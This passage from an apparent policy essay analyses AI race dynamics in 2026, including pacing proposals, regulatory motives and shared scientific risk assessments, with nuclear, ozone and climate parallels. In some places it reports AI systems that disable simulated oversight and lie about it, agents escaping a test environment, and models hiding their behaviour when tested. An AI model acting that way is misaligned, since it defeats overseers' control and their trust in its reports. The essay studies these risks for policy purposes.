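Investment plans didn't shrink despite the warnings. In mid-September Martin cited a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment would reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology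 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic pushed back some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Then, on November 30, Amodei published the sequel to his essay, with five principles for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve the next one. Anthropic also promised to observe a 14-day waiting period of its own as an experiment.

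Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. All the figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law from January 2027 and applied to every improvement | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
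| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, but even a week would be far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

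Part of this dispute is about alignment difficulty. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an early pause and an international deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be built safely. The leading country may be able to do the necessary work within its lead if the work takes a year, but if it takes ten, the country needs its rival to agree to slow down too.

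Tan's prediction held up well by this measure. The race continued, the prize was as attractive as ever, and the one laboratory that slowed down on its own gave up days or weeks. But 2026 is a weak test of his model. The July incident was much smaller than the disasters he imagines, and it did lead a major developer to ask for laws that would change its own payoffs, which is the exception he allows. If Congress passed such a law, the incident would have contributed indirectly, by changing what voters and companies were willing to accept.

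### Changed beliefs or other motives?

A company head who asks for rules after an accident may have become more worried, or may see an opportunity. Sacks takes the second view of Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

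The charge is stronger against some proposals than others. Audits and risk assessments cost small firms proportionately more, if the law covers those firms. The waiting period would mostly burden the leaders, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. A follower far behind would not have to wait and could use the time to catch up. A firm interested only in protecting its position would be unlikely to choose this rule.

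However, a slowdown could suit Anthropic in another way. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader accepts a careful slowdown more readily than a laggard does, because going slowly preserves its lead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. His fear could still be sincere, but a leader might support the plan whether its fear is modest or great, so his support is weaker evidence about q than the same words would be from a company in fourth place.

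The timing is some evidence that Amodei's change of position was real. He had long argued for regulation, but in 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down. Commercial motives for rules already existed then, so they can't by themselves explain why he changed his position in September 2026. His two reasons, faster progress and the July incident, can explain the change, but they came at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of it was due to the accident. He might have written much the same essay if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

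Market reactions give a rough idea of how costly investors thought restraint would be. AI stocks fell in the days after the September essay, when a joint slowdown looked possible. On the morning of the November sequel, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8%, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices respond to many things, but the rise gives little sign that investors expected the 14-day wait and the training delay to be very costly.

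Rivals may learn more from evidence inside the laboratories. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees know more than outsiders do, and many would lose money if their companies stopped. But their views affect the race only if they persuade the people who decide how fast development goes.

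### Castle Bravo and the test ban

In the nuclear arms race, an accident did contribute to an agreement. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands that the military had not evacuated, as well as a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

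The first official response was to blame the victims. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, though it had been outside. Within weeks of the accident, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. By August 1955, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

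The nuclear powers increased their testing from 16 tests in 1954 to 116 in 1958. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then observed an informal moratorium, with no agreed inspections, for almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. Countries carried out 178 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

The three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, nine years after Bravo. By then the Cuban missile crisis had given their leaders a more direct scare. Fear still didn't settle the dispute over verification. An underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which bans tests only in the atmosphere, in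 space and under water, where each side could detect cheating with its own instruments.

Bravo therefore helped to end the practice that had caused the harm, but the competition continued. The United States and the Soviet Union tested hundreds more weapons underground. Neither had much to gain by cheating, because the tests that the treaty allowed gave it most of what it wanted. An AI accident might lead to a similarly narrow agreement that rivals could sign without slowing down, such as one on how laboratories isolate models during dangerous tests.

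The motives in 1963 were mixed as well. The treaty made it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons, and China's government denounced it as an attempt by the existing powers to protect their monopoly. China's accusation was partly true, and it resembles the one Sacks made against Amodei. But whatever the signatories' motives, the treaty also greatly reduced radioactive fallout.

Two differences make the AI case harder. Scientists could measure fallout in milk and children's teeth, so governments could argue about how harmful it was but not whether it was there. An AI incident is evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, so people with different expectations can keep interpreting it differently. There may also be less time, because the test ban came nine years after the accident, while Amodei's September warning concerned the following 6 to 12 months.

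## Can shared scientific assessments bring rival states' beliefs together?

After an AI accident, each government hears mainly from its own experts and can dismiss its rival's experts as biased or uninformed. A shared scientific assessment is a report on the evidence, written by experts whom the rival states appoint jointly or all accept. It could give both governments the same account of the danger from a source that neither can easily dismiss.

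### How an assessment could change the game

The experts would begin by gathering evidence that both sides will believe. Suppose a test of the most capable AI systems gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger is real and 8% of the time if it isn't. B puts the risk at 2%. If B fully trusted the report of the test, an alarm would raise its estimate to 17%. But if A's government announces the result, B may think there is a 50% chance that A would have announced an alarm whatever the test showed. B's estimate then rises only to 3.3%. If a joint body that includes B's own scientists announces the result, B may put that chance at 5%, and its estimate rises to 11.6%. That is just past the 10% threshold in the worked example, so who reports the result can matter as much as the quality of the test.

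An assessment can also narrow the range of estimates officials can defend. Two governments that start from different beliefs won't reach the same estimate, but an adviser who still puts the risk at 1% would have to explain which part of the evidence is wrong. Finally, the body publishes its findings, so each government knows the other has seen them.

### Knowing that the other side agrees

Publication matters because two governments can agree about the danger without knowing that they agree. Suppose each reads the assessment in private and concludes that the risk is 15%. In the worked example, each will hold back only if it is at least 54% confident that the other will too. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessment persuaded the other, both will race, even though both think AI is too dangerous to build.

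A state may also race because it is unsure what its rival thinks it believes. For example, A may be certain that the report persuaded B but believe that B is only 40% sure it persuaded A. A then expects B to race in self-defense, so A races too.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the two leaders endorsed the same finding side by side, each would know that the other had heard it, but might still doubt the other's sincerity.

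Abraham and colleagues at RAND think a shared assessment is necessary but not sufficient. If the United States and China both judged that the risks of acceleration exceeded the advantage of finishing first, their incentives would favor cooperation. But in every version of the RAND model, a country accelerates if it believes its rival will. The two countries would therefore also need ways to share information, establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. A scientific report can help establish common knowledge of the danger, so that each country knows the other has a reason to hold back, but it can't verify that the other is doing so.

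### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the best-known assessment. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States did not nominate a member and declined to back the report, although it had backed the previous year's edition.

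As the report uses the term, loss of control would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. It would require an AI system that was capable enough, tended to use its capabilities harmfully, and was deployed where it had the opportunity to do so. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. The report concluded that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not yet operate autonomously for long enough, or resist shutdown well enough, to escape control.

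The *International AI Safety Report* says only that expert opinion on the probability of losing control "varies greatly". Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible result. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This usefully identifies what further research would have to settle. But the chapter would not contradict either a government that put q at 2% or one that put it at 30%.

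### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, says its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and other organizations and serve until February 2029. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

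Two Americans and two Chinese scientists nevertheless serve on the panel, in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement without recommending policies, and it excludes military uses of AI. This exclusion is a serious gap here because the case for racing rests largely on the military advantage the winner might gain. The panel can study how likely people are to lose control of AI, but not how much a government should fear its rival's victory.

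In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that nothing in the science guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. The panel did not estimate the probability of catastrophe or of losing control. It gave seven examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effects on productivity and jobs, but the likelihood of losing control was not among them.

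The panel's findings reached both capitals. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a story from China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted the panel's co-chair, Bengio, as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Washington can therefore be sure that Beijing has seen the warning, but it can't tell from a news story whether Beijing believes it.

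The US government's reaction was muted. The first UN dialogue on AI governance met in Geneva a few days later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

They also summarize a July discussion among policy specialists, some of whom saw more influence in Beijing. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and participants said these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. But they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. China's government seems to have adopted the report's categories, but it can use them without accepting any particular estimate of the danger.

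### Dialogues between scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have also met without waiting for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began at Ditchley Park in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Bengio convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

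The Ditchley statement warned that unsafe AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. In March 2024 the Beijing meeting proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or deceiving its developers. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 said that some systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. None of the four statements gives a probability of catastrophe. The red lines may be more useful than a vague probability because they describe behavior that both sides could look for.

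These statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on a strong warning. They are weaker evidence of what scientists in general believe, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to attend the meetings. The three efforts are also not independent of one another. Russell, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio leads it and co-chairs the UN panel, so a skeptical official could reasonably count the efforts' agreement as one opinion rather than three.

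### When do governments listen to scientists?

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a field that matters to policy. Their members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that governments turn to these networks when an issue is too uncertain for officials to know where their interests lie. The experts can then influence what each state wants, particularly if some of them work inside its government.

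Scientists in the AI dialogues clearly share values and a policy goal. They agree less about causes and about what would count as evidence of danger. The disagreements described in the *International AI Safety Report* are mostly about causes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research problem. Experts who don't agree on how to recognize danger will find it hard to persuade two suspicious governments.

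Three earlier assessments help show how much science can influence governments. In each case, the science might have changed what governments believed or given them a respectable reason to do what already suited them.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments and companies disputed the size of the danger for more than a decade. In 1986 about 150 scientists from several countries completed a joint assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization. The assessment gave negotiators a common set of predictions, and in September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs.

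Haas gives much of the credit to a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. The behavior of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supports this view. On March 4, 1988, its chairman wrote to three American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On March 15, an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere and that CFCs were probably part of the cause. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

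But DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, and the United States had little reason to cheat. Cass Sunstein's 2007 article *Of Montreal and Kyoto* cites American estimates from the 1980s that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the United States could have expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer. The United States was therefore in a harmony game, in which holding back is the best choice whatever others do.

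Nobody would have known about the cancers, or those benefits, without the research on ozone. The research changed what Americans believed, which in turn changed American interests. The protocol succeeded because the danger turned out to be large and the alternative cheap. An assessment of AI could produce harmony in the same way only if one country's restraint protected it even while its rival raced.

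### Climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN created in 1988, is the usual model for an AI panel. It has done what an assessment should do to beliefs. Its successive reports stated with growing confidence that people are warming the planet:

| Year | Finding on human influence | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | None |
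| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests it | None |
| 2001 | Likely responsible for most recent warming | 66% to 90% |
| 2007 | Very likely | Above 90% |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | Above 95% |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | Treated as a fact |

Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report line by line, so they can't easily disown it later. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2023. Most governments accepted the science, but knowing they were all in a prisoner's dilemma didn't get them out of it, because each country still bore the full cost of its own cuts and received only a small part of the benefit. Sunstein cites an estimate that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits.

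The United States and China announced joint climate goals in 2014, which helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later. By then solar power had become much cheaper, and smog had given China's government its own reasons to burn less coal. These changes in interests explain the timing better than the science, which had been public for years. A shared AI assessment could likewise fail to produce cooperation if it persuaded both governments that the risk was 8%, which would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma.

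### Nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter is closer to the AI case, because it predicted a catastrophe that nobody had observed and would also destroy the winner. In late 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block so much sunlight that temperatures far inland would fall well below freezing, even in summer. An attacker might therefore starve even if its enemy never fired back. In the payoff table, this lowered both T, the payoff for striking alone, and P, the payoff when both sides fight.

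American scientists almost immediately presented the nuclear winter finding in Washington and discussed it with Soviet colleagues in Moscow over a live satellite link. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, obtained similar results with a climate model adapted from an American one. In 1985 an international project with about 300 scientists published a longer assessment that also warned that crop failures could kill more people than the explosions.

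President Reagan evidently knew of the nuclear winter research. In a February 1985 interview, he said that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner, and he recalled the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 19th century. A month later, however, the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was a further reason for deterrence and missile defense, both of which it already supported. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act. But he was speaking many years later, and the failing Soviet economy and the 1986 Chernobyl accident had also given him reasons to think the arms race unwise. The research probably strengthened the beliefs of leaders who already feared nuclear war, but there is little sign that it persuaded any others.

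The science also kept changing. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a better model and found much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". Later researchers again predicted severe effects. An agreement based on the 1983 estimate might have collapsed three years later. Estimates of AI risk also come from arguments and models rather than observed catastrophes, so they may be just as unstable.

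### Why an AI assessment might fail

Governments may reject an assessment because of who wrote it. The United States voted against the UN panel even though Americans sit on it, and a finding can't become an accepted basis for a deal if one of the two main rivals rejects the body that produced it. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues also argued in *Tech Policy Press* in July 2026 that the panel's first report did not establish its independence. A government could not solve this problem by choosing more compliant scientists, because its rival would discount their conclusions.

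The most important evidence is also inside private laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, participants complained that outsiders see little of how the laboratories manage risk. If the laboratories hold back their most alarming results, even excellent scientists could agree on an estimate that is too low.

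Reports also go out of date quickly. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* said that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, though researchers had seen early forms of the relevant capabilities in particular laboratory settings. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI regained control, so the event didn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, but it was new evidence that the report could not have included. On September 23, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The UN panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, though the panel plans shorter briefs before then (United Nations, 2026).

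Consensus can also remove the information that a government needs most. The UN panel's members affirm only "broad" agreement with their report, and no member has to endorse every point. A warning that AI "may" cause a catastrophe could mean a risk of 1% or 60%. The panel could instead publish each member's estimate anonymously. A spread from 1% to 60% would disappoint anyone who wanted a single answer, but it would represent the members' views more accurately than a sentence they could all sign. A narrower range would also make cooperation easier, as it did for the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments.

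### What if the scientists agree that the risk is low?

A shared assessment could encourage states to race, although people who propose such assessments usually expect them to encourage caution. Like good news from alignment research, a trusted finding that the risk was only 5% would put two sides that had been holding back into a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the finding were correct, it could leave both sides worse off than if they had never read it. If the true figure were 2%, both would gain from the race by their own values, and the assessment would have kept them from giving up a fairly safe technology.

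Agreeing on an intermediate estimate can make one state more willing to race and the other more willing to halt. Suppose A's estimate starts at 30% and B's at 2%, and an assessment brings both to 8%. A would now race even if it trusted B to stop, but B would accept a halt backed by penalties. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone can impose the penalties.

A government that wants to race therefore has a reason to support an assessment it expects to be reassuring and to avoid one it expects to be alarming. The best time to set up an assessment is when neither side is sure what it will find.

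### Tests that both sides accept in advance

An assessment would be more useful if it included a joint test and the two governments agreed beforehand on how to interpret it. Each would write down how likely it thought a given result was if the danger were real, and how likely if it weren't. If the result then pointed to danger, B could not easily dismiss the test as meaningless afterward.

A would also be taking a risk. If a system passed the test described above, A's estimate would fall from 30% to 8.5%, below the threshold, and A would have to accept that its case for a halt without penalties had failed.

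Such a test is harder to design for current AI systems because they can sometimes recognize that they are being tested. If dangerous systems hid their behavior half the time, the test would catch only 40% of them instead of 80%. An alarm would then raise B's estimate to 9.3% instead of 17%, just short of the threshold, and a pass would lower A's only to 22%. Both sides would keep roughly their original estimates, even though the test could have settled the argument without this concealment. Research on detecting it could therefore help diplomacy more than another review of published studies.

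The assessors should also estimate the risk separately for a race, for slower development and for a halt, because a single figure for the danger of AI would not let states compare these options properly. A state choosing between racing and halting needs to know the total risk, while one choosing between racing and going more slowly needs to know how much risk haste adds.

A joint team could run the agreed tests on both countries' systems in a secure facility and publish only the results, on the same day in both countries. The laboratories would then not have to hand their secrets to a foreign government. The *Singapore Consensus* lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority. The two governments would still need some assurance that each laboratory had submitted its most capable system.

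In the summer of 1958, American, British, Soviet and other experts met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations on land. Within months, the Americans had new data from underground explosions which suggested that the network would miss more tests than the experts had thought. The governments had no agreed way to revise the experts' findings, and Soviet negotiators at first refused to reopen them because they suspected the Americans wanted an excuse to avoid a treaty.

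A later international group of seismologists, including Americans and Soviets, did better. From 1976 they met regularly in Geneva and ran joint trials in which countries exchanged earthquake data. They improved the exchange system after each trial, and it became the basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The work took 20 years and continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. It did not make governments want a test ban, but when they did want one, they already had a way to verify it that scientists on both sides trusted.
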